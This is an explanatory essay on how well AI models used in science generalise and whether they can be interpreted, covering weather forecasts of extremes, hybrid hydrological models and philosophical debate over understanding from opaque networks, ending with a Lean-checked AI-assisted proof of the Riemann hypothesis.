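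Agents that learn to control simulated machines can also perform well while predicting poorly. Many have an internal model that predicts how the agent's own representation of the world will change after each action. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared these predictions with the representations the agents later computed from what actually happened. Some agents that worked from images earned high rewards even though their predictions were already inaccurate after a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one type of agent that were trained on rewards and planned with the internal model alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts had been making up for the poor predictions.

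### Weather beyond the training data

Testing a network on unfamiliar cases should show more about what it has learned than testing it on familiar ones. AI weather models are well suited to this because they now beat physics-based models on many standard measures, and weather that is not in their training data keeps occurring.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. The pressure in these storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but the retrained model's forecasts barely went below 980. If a forecast began when the storm was already strong, the model predicted that it would weaken. Its forecasts of ordinary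 weather were as good as before, and removing the same amount of other data did no comparable harm.

The model did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data. It could then predict strong storms there, presumably because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. The version trained on all the data predicted the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well, but even its forecasts broke a basic physical rule. In a real cyclone, the force from pressure differences roughly balances the forces that arise from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts did not keep this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre.

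Some kinds of network may not fail the way FourCastNet did. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a network that generates artificial rainstorms. After training without the most extreme storms, it still produced storms that extreme.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on real records instead of retraining them. They collected cases from 2020 that broke a local record set between 1979 and 2017, including 162,751 heat records. One heatwave may count many times, because it can break records in many places. A leading physics-based model predicted these records better than three AI models at almost all forecast lengths. The more a heat record exceeded the old one, the more the AI models underpredicted it, which Zhang and colleagues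 took as strong evidence that the models extrapolate poorly.

*Beyond the record* (2026) objects that a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 40 or 44 degrees, the best forecast of the average is 40. If the record is 41, only a temperature of 44 would break it, and the forecast would then be 4 degrees too low even though it gave the correct average. The AI models in the comparison had been trained to predict averages, whereas the physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather.

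A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles on heat records in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext2. On a standard score for predicting whether a record would fall, WeatherNext2 was 24% better three days ahead.

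The comparison does not show that WeatherNext2 captures more physics. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, so most of the original misses came from forecasts that were too cool or too close together. The size of the gap also depends on which observations are used. At weather stations, 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every forecast from the two AI models in the study, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network could predict it using what it learned from warmer places. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

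There is some evidence that WeatherNext2 has learned physical relationships. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested it on tropical cyclones under its other name, FGN. It predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, although the strongest winds it predicted were too weak. Its training loss scored each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly require wind and pressure to be consistent with each other. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the errors in strength, its predicted wind and pressure still varied together much as they did in the reference data.

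## Whether building known processes into a network makes it interpretable

Liu and colleagues steered a network towards Newton's force by limiting how many past positions it could use. A more direct approach is to write the known equations into the model. A hybrid model joins process equations with a neural network, and the two are trained together. Its developers hope it will have the accuracy of a network and also provide named quantities, such as soil moisture.

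### Four ways to combine them

The leaky reservoir from the section on process-based models illustrates the main options. It holds 100 mm of water, receives 10 mm of rain, loses 2 mm to evaporation and releases a tenth of its storage to the river.

The loosest option is to have a network predict the outflow and the change in storage, and to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the error in the water balance. If the network predicts an outflow of 11 mm and a storage change of −2 mm, the day's balance is off by 1 mm. Training may leave that error in place if removing it would make the flow predictions worse. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds that the internal quantities of such networks need not correspond to anything physical.

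The architecture can also enforce conservation of mass. In the mass-conserving perceptron that Farmani and colleagues use, one gate sets the share of stored water that flows to the river, another sets the share that evaporates, and the unit keeps the rest. If the unit holds 100 mm and the gates are 0.1 and 0.02, then 10 mm flows to the river, 2 mm evaporates and 88 mm remains. Adding 10 mm of rain brings the storage to 98 mm. The unit conserves water whatever its weights are, which an ordinary LSTM does not guarantee.

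A third kind of hybrid keeps the process equations but uses a network to set their parameters. In the reservoir model, the network would output k, and may compute a new value every day. A fourth kind replaces one term with a network. For example, a small network could compute outflow from storage in place of the formula k × storage, while the water balance stays the same. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) mentions hydrological models of both kinds, but its experiments mostly concern networks that set parameters.

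### One training step through the reservoir

Suppose a tiny network computes k from the day's rain. It multiplies the rain by a weight w, subtracts 2.7 and applies the sigmoid function, which keeps k between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.05, and the river gauge records an outflow of 12 mm.

With 10 mm of rain, the network computes 0.05 × 10 − 2.7 = −2.2, which the sigmoid turns into a k of about 0.1. The reservoir equation then gives an outflow of 0.1 × 100 = 10 mm, which is 2 mm too low.

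Backpropagation runs through the reservoir equation as well as the network. The slope of half the squared error with respect to outflow is −2. A small rise in k raises outflow by 100 times as much, so the slope for k is −200. Multiplying this by the sigmoid's slope at −2.2, about 0.09, gives −18 for the sigmoid's input, and multiplying that by the 10 mm of rain gives −180 for w. With a learning rate of 0.0001, w rises to 0.068, k to about 0.117 and the outflow to 11.7 mm.

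The extra 1.7 mm also leaves the ground, so today's k affects tomorrow's flow. Training a real hybrid model therefore involves carrying slopes back through many days. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues run their model for two years at a time and compute the loss on the second year.

Because the network had no target value for k during training, k can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. If the store had wrongly held 80 mm, training would have pushed k towards 0.15 instead of 0.12, and the outflow would have matched the gauge just as well.

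### What hybrid models offer

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, used an LSTM to set the parameters of the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a process-based model with several stores. Across 669 British catchments, the hybrid had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an LSTM alone and 0.76 for SHM with fixed parameters. The contents of the hybrid's soil store can be read directly, whereas Lees and colleagues had to train probes to estimate soil moisture from an LSTM. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared this store with soil moisture data and concluded that the hybrid could recover quantities it had not been trained on.

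Conserving water can be a disadvantage when the measurements are wrong. The hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments and the LSTM in only three. Thirty-seven of those 44 were also the worst catchments for SHM alone, which suggests faulty input data. An LSTM can learn to correct for a gauge that records too little rain, but a model that conserves water cannot add the rain the gauge missed. The added equations also seem to help little in extreme events, where *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrid models performed about as well as LSTMs.

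Mass-conserving networks have also come close to LSTMs in accuracy. Farmani and colleagues started with a single unit and added processes to it one at a time, such as a limit on how fast water can soak into the soil. They used a Kling–Gupta skill score, which combines errors in timing, variability and average flow. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average flow. Its values are not comparable with Nash–Sutcliffe values. Across 15 American catchments, the best single version had a median score of 0.77, against 0.80 for an LSTM. In one snowy catchment, the best of 20 versions scored 0.29, against 0.69 for the LSTM, probably because the unit has no separate store for snow.

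*Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* reports a similar gap for 513 American catchments. Picking the best of nine small mass-conserving models for each catchment gave a median of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an LSTM with five memory cells. Both studies trained every model on one catchment at a time, which puts LSTMs at a disadvantage because they perform best when trained on many catchments together.

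In both studies, one process seems to have stood in for another. In the larger one, the researchers let a single-store model exchange water with the outside to represent groundwater crossing the catchment's borders. In snowy catchments the exchange mostly added water, which they attribute to the model's lack of a snow store. Farmani and colleagues let water drain from the bottom of their unit, and the median score in snowy catchments rose by 0.38. They suggest that this drainage represents a delayed release of water. But in their equations the drained water leaves the model and never reaches the river, so it cannot represent a delay, and the improvement must have another cause.

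### Nonsense that predicts well

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also gave the LSTM two deliberately poor process models. One, called Bucket, has a single store. The other, called Nonsense, sends rain first into the deep groundwater store and then up through the soil to the river. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues later retrained all the models with slightly different settings and got these median Nash–Sutcliffe scores:

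| Process model | With fixed parameters | With parameters set by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.865 |

With an LSTM setting the parameters, the single bucket did better than the realistic model, and even Nonsense did better than SHM with fixed parameters. The structure still mattered a little, since the Nonsense hybrid scored 0.06 below the LSTM alone. But a high score does not show that the process equations are right.

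A correlation with unobserved quantities does not show it either. According to Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, even models that misrepresent the catchment correlated well with outside data in the 2024 experiments. This can happen because almost any store that fills in wet weather and empties in dry weather will rise and fall with soil moisture.

### An entropy measure of what the network adds

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues used entropy to distinguish an LSTM that leaves the process equations alone from one that constantly adjusts them. Entropy is low for a number that stays in a narrow range and high for one that varies widely. For a number spread evenly over a range of width r, the entropy is the natural logarithm of r. It is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01, and it approaches minus infinity as the number becomes constant.

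They first computed the joint entropy of the parameters, but this measure favoured models with many parameters. Adding an independent parameter that varies only over a range of 0.01 lowers the joint entropy by 4.6, even though the LSTM adjusts the other parameters as much as before. They therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers its cells pass on each day, because every model in a comparison had the same number of hidden states. The reference was an LSTM without process equations. They interpret entropy below the reference as a sign that the equations made the task easier, and entropy above it as a sign that the LSTM had to compensate for them.

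To test the measure, they generated artificial river flow from a known model. It had one store, and its outflow was the storage to the power of 1.2, divided by 24. They then trained hybrids with different equations on this flow:

| Equations in the hybrid | Parameters after training | Entropy compared with the LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|
| The true ones | Almost constant, at the true values | Lower |
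| The true ones plus an unnecessary threshold | Threshold near zero, the others at the true values | Lower |
| One store, outflow equal to storage divided by k | k varies with the flow | Higher |
| Two stores of that kind in a row | Both values of k vary with the flow | Higher |

The third row is easy to check by hand. The model matches the true outflow if k equals 24 / S^0.2, where S is the storage in mm. That makes k about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and about 10 when it holds 100 mm. The LSTM made k fall at high flows in the same way. All four hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly, so comparing their accuracy could not have identified the right equations. The conditions were ideal, though, because the artificial flow contained no noise and the correct equations were among the candidates.

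### How the LSTM bypassed the stores

On real data from 671 British catchments, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of cases. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the Nonsense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the Bucket hybrid. The SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments. By this measure, the process equations, including the most realistic ones, usually made the LSTM's task harder.

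Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then looked at the parameters in a single catchment. The soil store in the Nonsense model has a maximum capacity, and any water above it flows to the river at once. The LSTM varied this capacity to match the amount of water already in the store. If the store holds 80 mm and the capacity that day is also 80 mm, another 10 mm of water runs straight through. The LSTM also kept the groundwater store at a nearly constant level, so that store was largely unused. As a result, the three stores behaved roughly like one store with a delay.

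In the same catchment, the LSTM left SHM's groundwater store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. The predictions were only slightly better than those of SHM with fixed parameters, so a hydrologist comparing the two flow curves would not have noticed the change in routing.

Both hybrids still conserved water, but the LSTM changed where it was stored and for how long, so the labels "soil" and "groundwater" no longer described what the stores did.

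The entropy figures alone would not have shown this. The Nonsense hybrid had a lower median entropy than the SHM hybrid because its structure was easier to reshape, so low entropy does not mean that the equations are still in effect. Entropy can also be high when they are. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let only one of SHM's eight parameters vary, which fixed most of the model, entropy was higher than with all eight free. They recommend inspecting the parameters as well, and in their study this gave the clearest evidence of bypassing.

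In their referee report on *When physics gets in the way*, Blougouras and Jiang (2025) objected that people usually add a network to improve a process-based model, whereas the study tested whether the process-based model helps the network. By the usual aim, the SHM hybrid is a success, since it raised SHM's median score from 0.75 to 0.84. They also argued that physical constraints can be valuable for estimating soil moisture or evaporation even if flow predictions do not improve. That is a reasonable defence of hybrid models in general, but it depends on the stores keeping their roles, which did not happen in the catchment described above.

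### One total and many ways to divide it

A hybrid can also give wrong values to its internal quantities without bypassing anything, because hybrids inherit equifinality from process-based models. For example, observations of evapotranspiration cover only the total, not how it is split among plants (transpiration), soil and wet leaves. If the total is 3 mm, a model may divide it into 2, 0.7 and 0.3 mm, or into 1, 1.5 and 0.5 mm. Both splits give the correct total, so training on the total doesn't favour either.

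*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* measured how much such divisions can differ. The researchers trained ten copies of a global model of water and carbon in which networks set the process parameters. When the copies differed only in their random seeds, their estimates of transpiration's share of the total spanned only 3 percentage points.

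The researchers then added a second loss that pushed each copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours. They removed from each update the part of this push that would, to a first approximation, have changed the fit to the observations. The estimates then spanned 49 percentage points, and every copy still fitted the test data better than the worst of the original ten. The true range may be wider, because the method only pushes neighbouring copies apart.

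Scientists often train several copies of a network and treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is reliable. Here the ten original copies agreed closely about something the data hardly determined, presumably because their shared architecture and training procedure favoured similar solutions.

### Which remedies help

Measuring the hidden quantity is the most direct remedy. In the study of 513 American catchments, a snow store trained on snow data had a median skill score of 0.95 for snow in snowy catchments. The same store trained only on river flow had a median below zero in those catchments, worse than always predicting the average amount of snow, though it predicted flow fairly well. Only the training data differed, since both versions used the same equations and the name "snow". A model with separate snow and soil stores, trained first on snow and then on flow, kept some of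 its skill at predicting snow.

Constraints can help when some quantities are too hard to measure. Collart, Gall and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover*, trained a network to set the parameters of a soil model from the genetic traits of microbes. In practice, only the carbon dioxide that the soil gives off can be measured often enough to train the model, so they added penalties for breaking 14 rules from ecology, such as the rule that many bacteria should go dormant once their food runs out. Their main test used artificial data, which let them compare every hidden quantity with its true value.

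| Training | Error in carbon dioxide | Error in hidden quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide only | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Carbon dioxide and the 14 rules | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| All six quantities observed | 0.035 | 0.016 |

The rules removed two thirds of the error in the hidden quantities without changing the fit to carbon dioxide. But the test was biased towards the rules, because Collart and colleagues had used the same ones to select the artificial data. When they selected new data with two of the rules changed, the error in the hidden quantities rose only slightly, to at most 0.026, but with the larger change the error in the parameters rose from 0.23 to 0.30. They also tried the method on real soils, where nobody had measured the hidden quantities. The model's results fitted the rules much better than those of an unconstrained model, which makes its explanation more plausible but doesn't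 show that it is correct.

Another option is to restrict what the network can change. The network in Xia's river model sets each catchment's parameters once, so it cannot change a store's capacity each day to let water through. This prevents one form of bypassing, but several sets of fixed parameters may still fit the flow equally well.

If the data and the constraints still allow many answers, researchers can report the whole range. They then avoid presenting a figure that looks certain to within 3 percentage points when the data allow a range of at least 49, though they still won't know how much water plants release. The range also shows which uses of the model are safe. All ten copies can estimate total evapotranspiration, but their predictions of how a drought or irrigation would change it may differ, because those effects depend on the plants' share.

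### When a variable deserves its name

Designers name a variable before training, so the name is a prediction about what the variable will represent afterwards. The best evidence for that prediction is that the variable matches measurements not used in training, in level as well as timing, because timing alone is too easy to match. The variable should also still play its intended role in the equations. If all new water passes through a soil store on the same day, the store is not acting as soil, however well its contents correlate with soil moisture. Even when a variable's name is justified, its value can be unreliable. "Transpiration" in the global model refers to a real process with its own place in the equations, but its size is uncertain as long as equally good models give different estimates of it.

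A hybrid with well-supported names is less semantically opaque than an ordinary LSTM, but it can still be partly inference-opaque. In the reservoir example, a hydrologist can see that k rose from 0.1 to 0.117 and calculate how much more water reached the river. The hydrologist can also see why k has that value, because the network that sets it has a single weight. When an LSTM with 64 hidden states sets k, the hydrologist can still calculate the effect on the river, but the reason for that day's value lies in hidden units that nobody has named.

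## Whether an opaque network can explain the world

A hydrologist who knew what every hidden unit in such an LSTM represented would understand the network, but hydrologists usually want to understand the river. Understanding a network may not improve our understanding of what it models. When Nanda and colleagues decoded the network that adds by rotation, they learned a lot about the network but nothing new about addition. The harder question is whether scientists can use a network to understand a river, a disease or a storm without understanding the network itself.

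### Sullivan's argument that they can

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) begins with a model that is easy to follow, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, it stays if three are like itself and moves if only two are. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed in a local minority of 30% or more.

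The model shows that individual preferences alone could produce segregation, without racist institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a real city also needs evidence that people there move because of these preferences. Researchers found limited evidence of this only years later. Until then, the model had high link uncertainty, Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

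Her argument about deep networks runs roughly as follows:

1. A model gives understanding of a phenomenon by helping people answer questions about the phenomenon, as opposed to questions about the model.
2. People can get such answers without knowing how the model carries out its task.
3. They cannot get them if they know only the model's inputs and outputs.
4. Deep networks are not black boxes of that extreme kind, because developers know how they trained and tested them and can partly check what they respond to.
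5. Equally opaque networks can give very different amounts of understanding, depending on the evidence that connects them to the phenomenon.
6. Therefore link uncertainty limits understanding, and opacity as such does not.

The second premise rests on cases like the factorial. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One program computes it by keeping a running product, while another first breaks the problem down into 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) and then multiplies. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials does not have to know which program it uses.

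For the fifth premise, Sullivan compares three networks. The first looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so she thinks the network can help them explain why a mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which dominated its training data. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems. It predicts schizophrenia well, although doctors find this difficult, but it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspect this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests is little help in predicting who will develop it. Deep Patient therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and its link to the causes of disease is weaker.

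The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% at distinguishing gay from straight men and 83% at distinguishing gay from straight women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which those hormones do not determine, and other evidence counts against the theory. In Sullivan's view, the network gives no understanding of why people have their orientation.

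### Objections to the argument

The comparison of the three networks supports the claim that evidence matters, but it cannot establish the whole conclusion. Because the networks are equally opaque, it cannot show whether a less opaque network would have given more understanding with the same evidence. Similarly, three plants in equally poor light may grow to different heights because one gets more water, but the poor light could still be limiting the growth of all three.

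The analogy with factorials is also weak. People know what a factorial is before they write any code, and Schelling's rule fits in a sentence. "Find the melanomas" names a task, but nobody has a similar statement of the rule the network uses to do it. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan answers that users must know an algorithm's goal, and that how it reaches the goal, including its learned weights, is implementation. This keeps the second premise consistent. But then whether a skin network responds to the mole or to a ruler beside it also counts as implementation, even though a doctor would want to know which it is.

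The most serious difficulty is that learning about the link often requires learning about the network. The pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from different hospitals looked well supported until researchers asked what it could be using besides the lungs. Sullivan accepts that the features a network relies on can matter for reducing link uncertainty, but she maintains that most of the work is done outside the network, such as by comparing it with other models.

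### A storm forecast and five conditions

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), asks a narrower question. A scientist has trained an ordinary network without giving it much knowledge of the subject, and has used it to predict an event. Does the scientist now understand why the event happens? He draws on several theories of understanding to set five conditions:

- There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
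- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist can reason with it.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

His main example is a set of 32 weather networks from 2021. They received four variables, including air temperature near the ground, on a global grid at two recent times, plus information about terrain and sunlight. They predicted the same variables for the next two time steps almost as well as a leading physics-based model. Suppose the forecast contains a thunderstorm.

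Beisbart looks for an explanation by writing the forecast as an argument. The premises are that the input describes the present weather correctly and that later weather depends on present weather in the way the network computes. It follows that the output describes the later weather correctly. But the second premise only restates what the network does. A physics-based forecast has a similar premise, but people can break it down into parts that include the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid motion, because programmers wrote those equations into the model. The network's premise might also break down into laws or causes, but nobody knows whether it does. The argument also contains too much, because the output is a list of numbers for the whole globe and the storm is a pattern in a few of them.

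The second condition, correctness, is hard to assess when nobody can state the explanation. A record of accurate predictions is some evidence that the network connects inputs with the right outputs. But it may do so without having an explanation, as with the transformer that predicted orbits accurately and failed to apply Newton's law.

A scientist can accept an opaque network's explanation only at second hand, by believing that the correct explanation is somewhere in the network without knowing what it is. Beisbart compares the scientist to someone who trusts that a friend knows where a party is but still doesn't know where to go.

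Reasoning with an explanation includes answering questions such as whether the storm would have formed if the air had been two degrees cooler. The scientist might answer by changing the input and running the network again, or by drawing on experience of what kind of weather leads it to forecast storms. Beisbart replies that the ability to answer by rerunning the network belongs to the scientist and the computer together, and that neither method relies on an explanation the scientist knows. A large physics-based model is also too complicated to run in one's head, but meteorologists can at least reason roughly from its laws.

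There can be reasons to think that a network meets the fifth condition and contains the right explanation. A weather network may receive temperature and pressure, which both affect later weather. Researchers might also find other relevant quantities in its hidden layers, but they would have to show that the network uses them, which the probes of river models did not do. In another study, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and designed the network so that its connections represented forces between bodies.

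He concludes that scientists typically do not know whether a network contains an explanation. This claim is weaker than saying that the network contains none, but it still rules out explanatory understanding, because people cannot accept or use an explanation they do not have.

### Many runs instead of one

Beisbart is more positive about other uses of a network. It can reveal connections between parts of a system, which gives people some grasp of the whole system even without an explanation. Running the network many times with different inputs can also help people find causes. In one climate study, a machine-learning model reproduced the observed warming when its input included the human contribution to the Earth's energy balance, but not without it. If the model tracks the climate correctly, this is evidence that human activity partly caused the warming.

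The method works without examining the model's internals, but it can mislead. Suppose a network predicts road accidents from umbrella sales. Lowering the sales figure lowers the predicted number of accidents, even though umbrellas don't cause them. Rain affects both sales and accidents but is missing from the input. Researchers can avoid this mistake only if they already know a good deal about which causes matter. Even a correctly identified cause is far from a full explanation. For example, the climate model does not show how greenhouse gases trap heat.

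### Finding an idea and defending it

Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* uses an older distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and the reasons for believing it (the context of justification). A chemist who gets an idea from a dream can test it without interpreting the dream. In his view, an opaque network can also be a source of ideas, as long as scientists justify the resulting claims in some other way.

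One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric and others are algebraic, including a whole number called the signature. Davies and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the two kinds were connected, but had no precise idea how. They proceeded in five steps:

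1. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a connection probably existed.
2. They measured how strongly each input affected the network's loss. Three numbers stood out: a geometric quantity λ and the two parts of a complex number μ.
3. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ were 6 and μ were 1 + i, for example, λ/μ would be 3 − 3i and the slope would be 3.
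4. They guessed a relation between the slope and the signature, constructed knots that violated it, and revised the guess.
5. They proved the revised version.

The theorem applies to a large class of knots called hyperbolic knots:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj<sup>−3</sup>

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj are the volume and injectivity radius of the space around the knot. The injectivity radius roughly measures how narrow that space gets. The formula limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature, and halving the radius makes that limit eight times as large.

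The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network's opacity gives no reason to doubt the theorem. One could object that the second step already involved some interpretation. Duede answers that this interpretation concerned only the inputs, whose meaning was known, and that a slower search through combinations of inputs could have found the same three numbers. That seems right, but it also shows how much the method depended on well-chosen inputs. If the network had received pictures of knots, a map of the important pixels would hardly have suggested the slope.

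In his other case, a network predicted the locations of aftershocks with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best theory. Researchers then found that three known physical quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. A revised theory can't be proved here, so it needs support from physics and earthquake observations.

### A proof that nobody has to take on trust

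Computer-checked proofs separate discovery from justification more completely. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If true, it would give the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

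On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. He guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from fixed rules. He did not publish it as an ordinary paper.

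The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
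4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, some of them by outside contributors in other programming languages, accepted it.

None of these checks involves Claude's weights. If Claude's suggestion had been a lucky guess, the proof would be just as valid. People have to trust the checking programs and the experts' reading of one short statement, but they do not have to trust the network.

Mathematicians still do not understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks do not explain the proof, and reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. By Beisbart's conditions, the argument is correct and people have excellent reason to accept it, but they cannot yet reason with it. Interpreting Claude's internal workings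 would probably do little to change this, because mathematicians need to understand the proof itself.

In other projects, the explanation comes soon after the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that has produced complete, checked proofs of research problems in about 24 hours. Mathematicians then write an account that other people can follow.

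### When the prediction is all there is

Duede's strategy requires a way to check the result without relying on the network. A hurricane forecast is useful only if people trust it before the storm arrives, when no such check exists. Past accuracy helps, but it helps least with the most dangerous storms, and a retrained weather model failed on Category 5 cyclones. Duede accepts this limit. He thinks scientists who treat a network's output as a finding in its own right will usually need to know how the network reached it, and he knows of no established reason to trust such outputs beyond the network's record on test data.

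Even a network with a perfect record of predictions can mislead the people who use it. Sullivan describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and classed patients with asthma as low risk. This was accurate because hospitals gave those patients treatment that kept their risk low. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed less care would have put them in danger. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the prediction, since they did not show what happens to such patients without that treatment.

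### How far the three philosophers disagree

The dispute is partly about the word "understanding". Sullivan counts a grasp of how something could happen as understanding, whereas Beisbart mainly asks whether a scientist knows why it did happen. Duede is mostly concerned with whether scientists can justify their claims. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, observes that most philosophers in this debate have considered how individuals use AI to explain phenomena, which is only one of several questions about AI and understanding. Sullivan, Beisbart and Duede all accept that a network can suggest good hypotheses even if nobody has examined its inner workings. Sullivan's reply brings her closer to the other two, since she says that models lead people to explanations instead of being explanations, and that most machine-learning models provide only how-possibly explanations.

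Sullivan and Beisbart still disagree about what is missing when Deep Patient predicts that someone will develop schizophrenia. If medical researchers established exactly how every item in a health record relates to the disease, then on Sullivan's account the link would be secure and the network could help explain the patient's illness. Beisbart would still want to know which items had led to this prediction. He seems right about the single patient, because two people can get the same prediction for different reasons. But the medical evidence would be enough to answer what causes schizophrenia in general, and nobody would have to examine the network's inner workings.

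Sullivan and Duede also disagree about the network's role once the evidence has been gathered. In the knot case, the theorem does not depend on the network. Sullivan holds that a well-supported model continues to explain, although she acknowledges the worry that the evidence may then be providing the whole explanation. Her view is convincing for Schelling's model, because people can state its rule and use it to explain why a neighbourhood changed. It is less convincing for the melanoma network, because a dermatologist would explain a biopsy by describing the mole's shape and colour, which does not require the network.
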